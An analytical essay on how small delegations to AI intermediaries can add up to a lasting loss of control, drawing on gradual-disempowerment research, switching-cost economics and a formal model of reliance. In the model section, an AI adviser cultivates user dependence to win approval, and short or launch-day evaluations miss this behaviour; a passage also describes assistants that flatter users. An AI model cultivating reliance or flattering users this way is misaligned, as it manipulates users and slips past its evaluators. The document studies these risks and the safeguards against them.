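# How Small, Attractive Delegations Can Transfer Control to AI Intermediaries

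## How giving up control in steps differs from ordinary delegation

Delegation means letting another party make a choice or carry out a task on one's behalf. People delegate to accountants, travel agents and babysitters, and now to AI systems. Many of these systems are AI intermediaries, which stand between a person and the information, people, goods or services the person wants to reach. A chatbot that recommends a plumber is one example. An AI agent answers questions and also takes actions for someone, such as buying, booking, writing code or sending messages. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegating involves handing over authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work.

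Each handover usually makes sense on its own, since the helper is faster, cheaper or better. The worry is about the sum. A run of small, sensible handovers could leave a person unable to act, choose or leave without the helper, although they never agreed to anything so large. Control, in this context, is the practical ability to change an outcome, to overrule whoever acts for you and to take the task back. A transfer of control is a lasting move of that ability to the intermediary, whatever rights the person still has on paper. (Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that whole societies could lose influence through incremental AI adoption.)

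### One assistant, four steps

Take a self-employed piano tuner who gets about thirty emails a week about bookings and starts using an AI assistant for them.

At first the assistant only makes suggestions, such as flagging that a concert hall needs an answer by Friday and listing two free slots. She saves a few minutes and misses fewer messages. She gives up almost no control, because she still writes every reply and can ignore the suggestions.

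Next, the assistant starts drafting her replies. She now corrects text instead of composing it, which saves her perhaps three hours a week. No message goes out without her approval. But she is losing the habit of working out a reply from scratch, and the assistant has built up the only record of her prices and her clients' quirks.

Next, the assistant starts sending the emails it drafts. Clients get an answer within a minute, even while the tuner is working on a piano, but she now learns what she has promised only after the email has gone out and can't be taken back. Tomašev and colleagues use nearly the same pair of tasks, drafting an email and sending one, to explain reversibility, and they call for stricter safeguards on tasks that can't be undone.

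Finally, she tells it to keep the week full but not crazy, and it decides which clients to accept, what to charge them and whom to put off. She has almost no admin left. Her instruction is vague, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents that interpret vague instructions have more discretion over how they carry them out. After a year she no longer knows why the school pays less than the church, or which clients pay late. She can cancel the subscription in two clicks, but going back to running her own bookings would take much longer.

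Researchers have drawn up ladders like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. A recent version, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), sorts agents by the role left to the user. An "operator" makes the plans and calls on the agent when she wants it. A "collaborator" shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A "consultant" lets the agent lead; she can pause it, comment and ask for changes, but may have no way to take control directly. The agent turns to an "approver" only in specified risky situations, and an "observer" can only watch.

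The paper's most useful claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable assistant can still ask before sending each email. So better AI doesn't by itself lead the tuner to go from letting the assistant draft emails to letting it make decisions, but the product's default settings or her own wish to be done with email might.

### More able today, less able alone

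The tuner's outside option is what she could still achieve if she stopped using the assistant today. It is easy to overlook because she doesn't see it during her working week.

Suppose she managed fifteen tunings a week before she had the assistant. A year later, she manages twenty-two with it, but if she lost it, she would manage eleven.

The last number would drop below fifteen partly because skills fade without practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies to AI agents: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, so the operator is least prepared to step in when the system fails. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that AI help can raise a person's performance in the short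 run and still leave them worse off in the long run than no AI at all. The number would fall even if the tuner kept all her skills, because her client records are in the assistant's memory and she has taken on more customers than one person can keep track of by hand.

The word "empowerment" can refer to either number, which causes a lot of confusion. The assistant has empowered her if the word means more capability today, since she went from fifteen to twenty-two, but the drop from fifteen to eleven counts against that if it means a lasting ability to shape outcomes. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) builds a formal theory on the lasting sense and defines a person's power as what they can still guarantee whatever the adviser tells them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead assesses whether someone's beliefs are accurate and whether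 their judgements and actions fit their own values. By that standard, a person can be disempowered with every capacity intact, for instance by having an AI write a public comment that misstates their position.

The gap between the twenty-two tunings a week she does with the assistant and the eleven she would do on her own matters because the company behind the assistant can charge for it. If the company raises its price to the proceeds of nine tunings a week, the tuner keeps the proceeds of thirteen. That is less than the fifteen she started with, but more than the eleven she would have without the assistant, so she stays this month.

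Economists would say that she faces a switching cost, which is the money, time, data, audience or skill that a person loses by moving to another provider or doing without one. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, finds such costs wherever a customer would have to repeat an investment specific to one seller when moving to the next, as with learning a software package or moving a bank account. With an AI assistant, the investment is largely what it has stored about its user. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving means losing that tailored memory and teaching a new system from scratch. Lock-in occurs when switching costs are so high that people stay even when the provider treats them worse, as many creators and sellers who depend on online platforms have experienced.

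Lock-in has limits, though, because people relearn old skills faster than they first learned them. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept this in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, but they are concerned that people may need a skill while they are still relearning it. A tuner with savings should therefore leave, since she would drop from thirteen to eleven for a while and then climb back to fifteen, but a tuner with rent due on the first of the month may not be able to afford the drop.

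Competition can help too. Klemperer notes that in the simplest models, companies compete so hard for new customers that the early discounts fully offset the later high prices, and buyers come out even. He doubts that this usually happens, and in most of the theory he surveys switching costs raise profits, but he also concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets. Even if the discounts did fully offset the later prices, they would compensate the tuner only in money, and she still would not have her client list back.

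### Doing less is not the same as losing control

People often confuse three things that are separate in the tuner's story: doing less of a task, depending on a helper, and losing the ability to overrule or replace the helper.

Doing less for oneself is mostly harmless. Plato has Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful, and Margondai and colleagues grant that writing, printing and the calculator never brought the collapse critics feared. They think AI differs, partly because companies often design it to maximise use. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but not empowerment, unless the skill was essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on their values.

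Depending on a helper means that things would go badly if the helper disappeared, as everyone depends on the electricity company. Reliance, a narrower term, is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the intermediary's advice or action without independent judgement. If the tuner sends nine drafts in ten unread, her reliance is about 90 percent. She could lower it right away by reading them, as long as she can still tell a good draft from a bad one.

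That proviso matters because an unused veto preserves control only if its owner knows enough to use it and can survive the consequences. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction by the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and the initiative. An AI system that proposes the options can gain real authority even while managers keep the right of final approval. The tuner might insist on approving every booking and still have little say if she sees only the three clients that the assistant shortlisted.

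### When a transfer is harmful

A transfer of control counts as harmful when three things are true together:

- The practical ability to change the outcome has moved to the intermediary.
- Getting it back is costly.
- The interests of whoever now holds it can differ from the person's own.

The wording "can differ" is deliberate, and people will disagree with it. It follows a school of political philosophy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) surveys. On this view, a boss who may fire anyone at will has power over the staff even in years when nobody loses a job. The standard objection is that this view counts far too many relationships as domination. A devoted carer could push a frail patient down the stairs, and it seems absurd to object to the carer on that ground. Some philosophers would therefore count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Others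 answer that where the law punishes abuse, the carer does not have unchecked power.

AI intermediaries very easily meet the condition of possible conflict. The company that runs the assistant has its own revenue to consider, and Tomašev and colleagues add that training can go wrong without bad intent, when developers reward a system for something slightly different from what they wanted. So the other two conditions must rule out nearly all the cases that don't qualify. Three everyday cases show how they do this.

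A patient under anaesthetic can't overrule the surgeon, so for a few hours the surgeon has complete control of the operation. But the operation ends, and the patient chose this surgeon and can choose another next time. The patient also hasn't become less able to manage without a surgeon, since they could never have removed their own appendix. The surgeon's interests can differ from the patient's (someone paid per operation may recommend too many), which is one reason for consent forms, licences and malpractice suits. The patient depends heavily on the surgeon, but without a harmful transfer of control. The arrangement would look more worrying if the patient needed treatment every month from the only specialist within reach.

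The driver using navigation is a harder case. Oberman describes a person who checks the directions at first, finds them reliable, stops checking, and a year later follows, turn by turn, a route they could not reconstruct alone. He counts losing the habit of overruling the directions as a loss of control, which is in tension with Sharma and colleagues' relaxed view of GPS. Both can be right, because Oberman asks what the driver could still guarantee if the directions were bad, while Sharma and colleagues ask whether the driver is acting on accurate beliefs and their own values. Some evidence suggests that the skill does fade. Margondai and colleagues cite work by Dahmani and Bohbot in which people who had relied more on GPS over their lives had poorer spatial memory when navigating unaided, and a three-year follow-up had similar results. Margondai and colleagues also warn that several findings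 in this area are correlational.

Still, the driver can install a rival app in a minute. Although driving without any app has become difficult, the ease of replacing this one is enough to keep the case out of the harmful category. That judgment would change if every app got its routes from the same supplier. Being able to switch apps also doesn't help a driver in a mountain valley without a signal.

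An employer with one irreplaceable employee meets the test, even without AI. Suppose only one bookkeeper at a small firm understands the payroll, because the owner made sensible savings by letting her choose the software and keep the passwords, and by not hiring a second clerk. The owner formally has the power to dismiss her tomorrow, but nobody would get paid that month and a successor would need half a year to untangle the system. Her interests also differ from the owner's when it comes to her salary. Meeting the test doesn't settle how bad the situation is, however. The bookkeeper needs the job, and the likely damage is an expensive pay rise.

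Most delegation does not come close to meeting this test. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep real decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly defines a user's right to authorise an agent as revocable and limited in scope, since delegation that cannot be revoked starts to resemble a transfer of the account.

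The piano tuner risks no harmful transfer of control while the assistant only suggests and drafts messages. Once it sends them itself, she can no longer veto individual messages, but she can quickly switch the feature off. A harmful transfer becomes possible only when the assistant makes decisions, and even then it depends on the details. For example, she may keep all the convenience and most of the control if she downloads her client records every month and handles the bookings herself one week in ten.

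## The argument that individually sensible steps can add up to lasting loss of control

The piano tuner could lose control of her bookings while the rest of the world carried on as before. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if most people, companies and governments delegated to AI in the same way. They conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if each AI system followed its instructions.

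Their case comes down to five premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people.
2. AI offers institutions a competitive substitute for people in nearly every role.
3. Those who decline the substitute lose ground to those who accept it.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
5. The combined loss may be impossible to reverse.

Most of this argument concerns labour, since the fear is that AI will do the work of clerks, soldiers and songwriters. AI intermediaries matter when people still have money and votes but let AI steer how they use them. A shopper whose assistant picks the brands has lost some influence over the economy without losing her job. Intermediaries also affect how hard it is to refuse AI or to go back after adopting it.

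### Institutions serve people partly because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues think people may influence institutions more by being needed for their labour than by voting, striking or boycotting. Economies, armies and bureaucracies can't run without human labour, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending, funded mostly by money people earn from working, makes up about 70 percent of GDP.

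Their best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and depend less on taxpayers. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and neglect everyone else more. Norway has a great deal of oil, but its government didn't do this. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Raymond D, 2025), by Raymond Douglas, joint first author of the original paper, proposes Norway as one of the cases to study. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so perhaps a state that already answers to its citizens can keep doing so when it needs their taxes less. But Norway still needs their labour, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither.

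Some people who accept the conclusion disagree about the mechanism. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog essay that endorses the paper, questions whether the link between taxation and representation is crucial. It puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or stop turning up for work.

One objection is that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, as *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could survive while politicians ask AI systems what to legislate, how to draft it and what the existing law means. This is the same gap between formal and real authority, at the scale of a country. The vote would remain a serious check as long as voters could recognise bad advice and had someone else to elect.

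### A substitute that is hard to refuse

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the sums, but someone still had to know which sums to do, whereas AI may eventually do both. Companies can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Kulveit and colleagues extend the point from work to decisions, since AI could choose a company's suppliers and investments and steer what consumers buy. AI would then be acting as an intermediary, and this role could spread even if wages did not fall.

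They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that don't, and governments to face the same pressure from rival states. Individuals face pressure from network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. Once AI handles much of a society's conversation and entertainment, a person who avoids AI misses part of social life.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect all this to move more slowly. They think AI will transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by AI's capabilities. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents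 wrote in their first tests. If they are right, a company that keeps its staff won't fail next year, and regulators and unions have time to respond.

However, slow adoption mostly delays the process rather than changing its direction, and Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that existing institutions can cope without reform. They want serious reform, and they count the resistance to self-driving cars among the obstacles to progress. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* cites a suggestion by Benjamin Todd that the process might take five to ten years, which would leave very little time to reform a civil service.

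Building AI that complements people could delay a loss of control. Raymond D would like developers to measure how well AI works with people, not only how well it works alone. But most of the profit may come from removing the person entirely, because a company that automates nine tenths of a job still has to employ someone for the rest. Advances that make AI more helpful to workers may also make it better at replacing them, so building complementary AI might not delay the loss of control by much.

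Another objection is that customers can leave, and a company that expects them to leave has a reason to treat them well. AI agents might make leaving easier. In the *Delegation Rights* model, users with agents bargain better with a platform if they have a protected right to let the agent operate their accounts, and worse if the platform can veto that access. The right may also create safety and privacy harms that fall partly on others.

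But switching AI assistants puts pressure only on the assistant's maker. It doesn't restore a society's need for human workers, and giving up AI altogether is a much bigger step than switching. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible end state to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system. People can dismiss their lawyer, but they will probably have to hire another one.

Raymond D thinks many readers mistakenly took the paper to mean that competition drives the whole process, as the argument so far may suggest. Societies already contain patterns that spread and gain influence without anybody intending it, and some of them can do so without competition. A technology can also feed one of a person's drives at the expense of the rest, as certain drugs do, without giving anyone a competitive advantage. The piano tuner automates because she is tired of email, and no rival is forcing her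 to. Even a world government that could regulate competition between companies and countries would still contain flattery, coalition-building and vote-buying. Readers who attribute the problem only to competition may think that controlling competition would solve it.

### How the total escapes notice

Each step may be sensible on its own. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, cites research going back to 1954 in which statistical prediction outperforms human judgement in some domains. He has argued for handing more decisions to AI for that reason, but he still worries about where doing so will lead.

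Decisions that are each sensible can add up to a bad result. Suppose a town has forty restaurants, and an AI booking service makes each one that joins $200 a month better off. Each restaurant that joins also costs every other restaurant $10 a month. Those outside lose some phone bookings, and those inside pay a slightly higher fee because the service has become harder to do without. Every owner does better by joining, however many others have joined. Yet once all forty have joined, each has gained $200 a month and lost $390 because the other 39 joined, so all are $190 a month worse off than when they started. An owner who quits alone loses another $200, so a review of any single contract would still show a benefit.

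Other harms appear too late for anyone to take them into account. If a bank expects AI to make its lending decisions in five years, it has little reason to train loan officers now, and in five years it will have few to fall back on. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Expecting AI to take over lending helps make it happen, even if the AI turns out to be only mediocre at the job.

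Each decision also starts from where the previous one ended. When the tuner considers letting her assistant set prices, she compares that with her current arrangement, in which it already sends emails for her, rather than with doing everything herself, as she once did. Saving another ten minutes looks like a clear gain. She may never ask whether she would have agreed at the outset to all the delegations together.

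Meanwhile, delegations become harder to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how lock-in often comes from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate, more than from technical superiority. Railways are one of his examples. The United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to establish the one that became standard. A railway company could have chosen another gauge afterwards, but its trains would then have been unable to run on other companies' tracks.

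### Losses that spread, and the missing brakes

Normally one institution can correct another, as when a government restrains a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions' influence on one another can also spread the damage. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence public policy and cultural attitudes. A company that profits from replacing people with AI could do the same to win favorable rules, then use those rules to grow further.

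Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere, such as from the economy to the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the state, which no longer relies on their taxes. If a later government cuts the payments, they can't threaten to withhold their labour.

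Jedlička's main objection is that feedback in this account only reinforces the risk. He makes the same criticism of a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He finds both largely technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as the main driver of history and society as mostly shaped by it. He argues that both leave too little room for people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, and for differences between countries. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so he expects several paths, some of which might reverse or break off suddenly.

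He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become powerful enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. This could happen before that AI arrives. His precedents include the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the screenwriters who contested the use of AI in 2023. He adds that many workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

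The critique seriously weakens the picture of a smooth loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they spend far more space on why coordination would fail, for instance because AI surveillance could help a state head off protests. Still, people might resist and fail. Jedlička grants that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, that failed uprisings can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

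He also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people and companies whose livelihoods depend on AI and who would defend it. This may be the most important part of his paper for intermediaries. If forty restaurants can't do without a booking service, their owners have a reason to oppose shutting it down, even those who wish they had never joined. So dependence can create both the resentment behind a backlash and the opposition to it.

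### Who would end up with the control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of sceptical notes, starts from property rights. Even if human labour became worthless, humans would still own the capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to those owners. If they did earn wages, competition from ever more copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The author therefore expects power to end up with a small number of people and sees little reason why all humans would lose it. The author roughly guesses that everyone losing power despite technically reliable AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

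Raymond D, on the other hand, expects that property rights won't hold by default, and complains that many models assume they will. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owners can lose their position during rapid growth. But the aristocrats lost theirs to other people, so the example is weak evidence that humans as a whole would lose out to machines.

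Owning an AI system may also give people less control than it appears to. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen assumes that humans will own every AI system and therefore control it. The essay argues that many owners will let their systems run on their own because checking on them takes time and money. A shareholder who never checks what her AI-run company does may have little say in it, even though she still owns it.

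For people who depend on an AI intermediary, this dispute matters less than it seems. If control moves from ten million customers to a few hundred shareholders, the customers have lost it even though humans still hold it. The sceptic's alternative outcome can therefore meet all three conditions for a harmful transfer of control.

One possible safeguard is to give everyone a personal AI that faithfully represents them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to such an AI could increase people's effective control, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, summarizes the counterargument that ordinary competition can still produce a race to the bottom even if personal AIs are perfectly faithful. In the restaurant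 example, a faithful AI adviser would tell each owner to join.

People also might not choose a faithful AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the best case for the view it disputes by imagining about twenty leading developers, with hundreds of companies adapting and selling their models. Customers drift towards assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and sellers put less effort into truthfulness. Truthful assistants remain on sale, but fewer people want them. This scenario was more convincing than its author expected, although such half-faithful AI might not last, because developers would use millions of AI systems to work on making AI more faithful.

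### When a loss becomes permanent

In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki set two conditions for permanent disempowerment. Humanity must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring that influence. Neither dependence nor a temporary handover meets this standard.

They therefore distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely people are to avoid losing it for good. Imagine a government that lets AI run its benefits office for ten years. Officials have little day-to-day influence there, but the loss isn't permanent if parliament can end the contract and the ministry can rebuild the office. We can't infer much about permanent loss from low influence today without also checking whether people could regain it.

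This is a much stricter standard than the test for a harmful transfer, which requires only that control be difficult to get back. A shopkeeper who would need three years to rebuild her customer list has suffered a harmful but reversible transfer. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how individually reasonable delegations could meet the stricter standard by together weakening the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. But they insist that anyone who claims this will happen must show why attempts to restore control would fail.

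A sceptic can accept all this and still suggest waiting. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a gradual process, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to understand it, and they will have powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone were losing out, everyone would have a strong incentive to fix it.

If people wait for visible harm, they may miss the last good chance to act. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* distinguishes the disaster itself from an earlier point of no return, after which no plausible way out remains. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy could appear to thrive while human influence over it shrank. Waiting is reasonable for losses that show up early, such as a rising booking fee, but it works badly for lost abilities that people miss only in an emergency. Kulveit and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable and say that intervention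 is still possible.

### What evidence about intermediaries could test

Studies of AI intermediaries can't show whether states would neglect citizens whose labour they no longer needed. Answering that question requires data on wages and taxes and the history of states such as Norway. A few years of records also can't establish that a loss is permanent, because people may reverse it the year after the records end.

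The premise that refusal puts people at a disadvantage is much easier to test. Researchers can compare people who decline an intermediary with those who accept it, and see whether those who decline do worse as more of their neighbours sign up. If they do as well when nine in ten have joined as when one in ten had, the restaurant example doesn't apply to that market. It would also help to know whether intermediaries use their profits and their users' dependence to obtain more favourable rules, and whether organised users have ever forced them to change course. Evidence that intermediaries gain such rules would support the idea that losses reinforce one another, while evidence of successful user pressure would support Jedlička.

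The most useful evidence would come from people who stop using an AI service. Raymond D wants a set of indicators for tracking loss of influence. Models in which reliance grows with use predict that going back gets harder over time. If people who quit after five years regained their old results within a few weeks, the fear that delegation becomes harder to reverse would look overblown for that service, however heavily they had relied on it.

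## A mathematical model of reliance that grows with use

Some AI safety researchers have long proposed "boxing" a powerful AI system, which means letting it answer questions but not act. This seems safe because people are free to ignore its answers. Oberman considers a long relationship, in which someone who could reject any single answer may drift into following most of them. He works out when an adviser gains by encouraging that drift.

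### Two equations for reliance

In each round of the model, the adviser sends a message and then the person acts. Reliance, written ε (epsilon), is the chance that the person does what the message directs. Otherwise, they do what they would have done without the message.

The first equation describes how the person's situation changes:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(xₜ) + εₜ D(xₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the situation, such as where a driver is on the map, t is the round number and m is the message. T₀ gives the probability of each possible next situation when the person acts alone, and D gives the probability when they obey the message. The sign ~ means the next situation is a random draw from the mixture of T₀ and D. At a reliance of 0.3, the driver takes the turn the app suggests three times in ten on average and otherwise chooses her own.

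The second equation describes how reliance itself changes:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ) (1 − εₜ)

The fading rate δ (delta) is the share of reliance that wears off each round. The growth rate η (eta) depends on the message, and is high for flattering or engaging messages that build dependence. The last bracket, 1 − ε, is how much further reliance can grow. Suppose reliance starts the round at 0.40, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.10. Fading reduces reliance to 0.38, and the message adds a tenth of 1 − 0.40, or 0.06, so reliance ends the round at 0.44. If η were zero, it would end at 0.38. If η were 0.10 for every message, reliance would settle at η/(η + δ), or two thirds.

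### What the person can still guarantee

To define power, Oberman imagines a contest. The person picks the best plan they can, and the adviser then picks the messages that damage that plan most. Whatever value survives is what the person can guarantee:

W(x, ε) = max over plans, min over messages, of V

V is the total value of all future rounds. Each round counts for slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The full definition repeats the calculation for every goal a person might have, so it doesn't require guessing which goals are common, as some other mathematical measures of power do.

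In his smallest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task that they value at 1 and an easy one that they value at 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task. At a reliance of 0.3, a hostile adviser could send them to the easy task three times in ten, so they can guarantee an average of only 0.7 a round. At any reliance ε in this example, they can guarantee 1 − ε.

Oberman proves that more reliance never raises the guarantee in the wider model either, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person might do. A chatbot that can write any text roughly meets that condition. He also proves that the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², but this bound is very loose. When γ is 0.95, the most the person could ever get in the example is 20, and the bound already reaches 20 at a reliance of ε = 0.05.

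A helpful adviser also lowers the guarantee. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, the person gets the full value of 1 every round, but they could secure only 1 − ε if the adviser began acting against them.

### When cultivating reliance pays

The adviser in the model has one goal, the user's approval. In each round it can answer, which earns the most approval now and builds no reliance, or cultivate, which earns a little less now and builds some. Its approval in a round is

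r = q(m) + αε

where q(m) is the approval for the message's content and α (alpha) is the extra approval that reliance brings. The idea behind α is that people who already defer to an adviser second-guess the same answer less and rate it higher.

One cultivating message costs the adviser c in approval now. It raises reliance by η(1 − ε), so it adds αη(1 − ε) to the approval in every later round if reliance doesn't fade. Those later rounds count for γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Cultivating therefore pays when

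αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) > c

The left side is largest when reliance is zero. Setting ε to zero and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c)

An adviser at or below this level of patience has nothing to gain from cultivating. For a more patient one, solving the same inequality for ε gives the reliance at which it stops:

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ)

The AI intermediary cultivates reliance only at the start, because earlier gains last longer. It stops when too few independent decisions remain to be worth winning over, and from then on it always gives its most helpful answers.

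Oberman's main numerical example sets α to 1, c to 0.1 and η to 0.01, with no fading. The patience threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At a patience of 0.95, equivalent to looking about 20 rounds ahead, the first cultivating message adds 0.01 × 19 = 0.19 in future approval at a cost of 0.10. The gain shrinks as reliance grows, falling to 0.10 when reliance reaches about 0.47. Reaching that level takes 64 rounds because each message extends reliance to only 1 percent of the remaining decisions.

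| Patience (γ) | Reliance when cultivation stops | Cultivating rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Never starts | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 |

The same reward can thus produce an assistant that simply gives advice or one that also cultivates reliance, depending on how long the relationship lasts. This is the paper's most useful result, because a developer who tests an assistant only in short conversations could miss the cultivating behaviour.

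Session length has a similar effect. Suppose the user's reliance returns to zero after every session. In a 15-round session, the adviser gains about 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds from a cultivating message in the first round, just under the 0.10 it loses by sending the message, so the optimal adviser never cultivates. In a 16-round session the gain is about 0.102, so the optimal adviser cultivates once, and reliance reaches only 0.01. In a 30-round session it cultivates 12 times, and reliance reaches about 0.11.

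Fading matters just as much because it raises the threshold to c/(αη + c(1 − δ)). If 5 percent of reliance wears off each round, the threshold is about 0.952, and the adviser with a patience of 0.95 no longer cultivates reliance. Oberman calls his reliance equation a caricature and doesn't estimate these rates from real users, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism but can't predict what any assistant will do.

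### What a launch check, a cap and a reset can limit

Oberman measures the person's total loss with an index that has three parts:

loss = value already steered away + guarantee no longer available − credit for a helpful adviser

The first part covers lasting changes in the person's situation. The second covers what a hostile adviser could still take from them. The third, the credit, is the difference between what the adviser's actual messages leave the person with and what hostile messages would. For the kind adviser, the second and third parts cancel and the index is zero, even though the person has lost control. It therefore makes sense to look at the parts separately.

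An evaluator might check an adviser once, at launch, confirming that people follow little of its advice and that no single message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. The second condition always holds, because a message shifts behaviour only to the extent that people follow it. An adviser that passes at a reliance of zero will still meet this condition at 0.47, because the permitted shift grows with reliance. A patient enough adviser will also exceed any ceiling the evaluator promises for the loss, short of total loss.

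However, the proof covers only a weak check, in which evaluators look at reliance on launch day and ignore how long the relationship will last. An evaluator who knew the adviser's patience could calculate the stopping level in advance, and one who measured reliance every month could see it rise. Oberman does not analyze such adaptive checks.

A cap keeps reliance from rising above a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation. With a cap of 0.1, the person in the example can guarantee at least 0.9 a round. The adviser may still gain by cultivating reliance up to the cap.

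In the main example, wiping reliance every 15 rounds removes the adviser's incentive to cultivate it. But a reset doesn't limit how much reliance can build up within a session. If each message captured 10 percent of the remaining decisions instead of 1 percent, reliance could reach 0.77 in 15 rounds, and sessions would have to be cut to two rounds to remove the incentive. Choosing a safe session length therefore requires knowing how fast reliance grows.

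Deleting an assistant's memory also has a practical limitation, because it leaves the user's habits in place. Oberman allows for a trusting user who starts each session already somewhat reliant on the assistant, and a reset helps that user less.

Neither safeguard can reverse harm already done. In another of his examples, the person starts in a good situation and can fall into a bad one that they can't leave. Suppose a cap holds reliance at 0.05 and the adviser always directs the person towards the bad situation. After 50 rounds, the person has only about an 8 percent chance of still being in the good one. Resets have the same limitation. If an assistant has talked the piano tuner into giving up her contract with the concert hall, wiping its memory won't bring the contract back.

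### Companies that invest in customers and then charge them

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in pricing for decades. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes it with a model of two companies and two periods.

Suppose two companies can each run an AI assistant for $100 per customer per year, and switching companies after the first year costs a customer $60 in time and lost data. In the second year, the company that has the customer can charge just under $160, because its rival won't charge less than $100 and switching costs her another $60. Both companies foresee this, so in the first year they compete for her until the price falls to $40. She pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

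The early discount resembles the adviser's sacrifice of approval, and the locked-in customer resembles the reliant user. But the customer breaks even only because the companies bid for her. Oberman's model has a single adviser, so no competition forces it to compensate the user in advance. Patience also has a different effect in the two cases. A company that values next year's money at half of this year's would still offer a discount, of $30 instead of $60, while an adviser below the patience threshold doesn't invest at all.

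Even when companies compete for new customers, the first-year discount may not make up for the higher price later. If switching cost $150, the first-year price would have to be minus $50, but a company may stop at zero because paying people to sign up would attract some who take the money and never buy anything. The customer then pays nothing in the first year and $250 in the second, which is $50 more than if switching were free. Farrell and Klemperer add that companies may spend their expected profits on advertising instead of discounts, and that they can exploit locked-in customers through poor quality as well as high prices. If an assistant is free, lowering its quality may be the easier way to profit.

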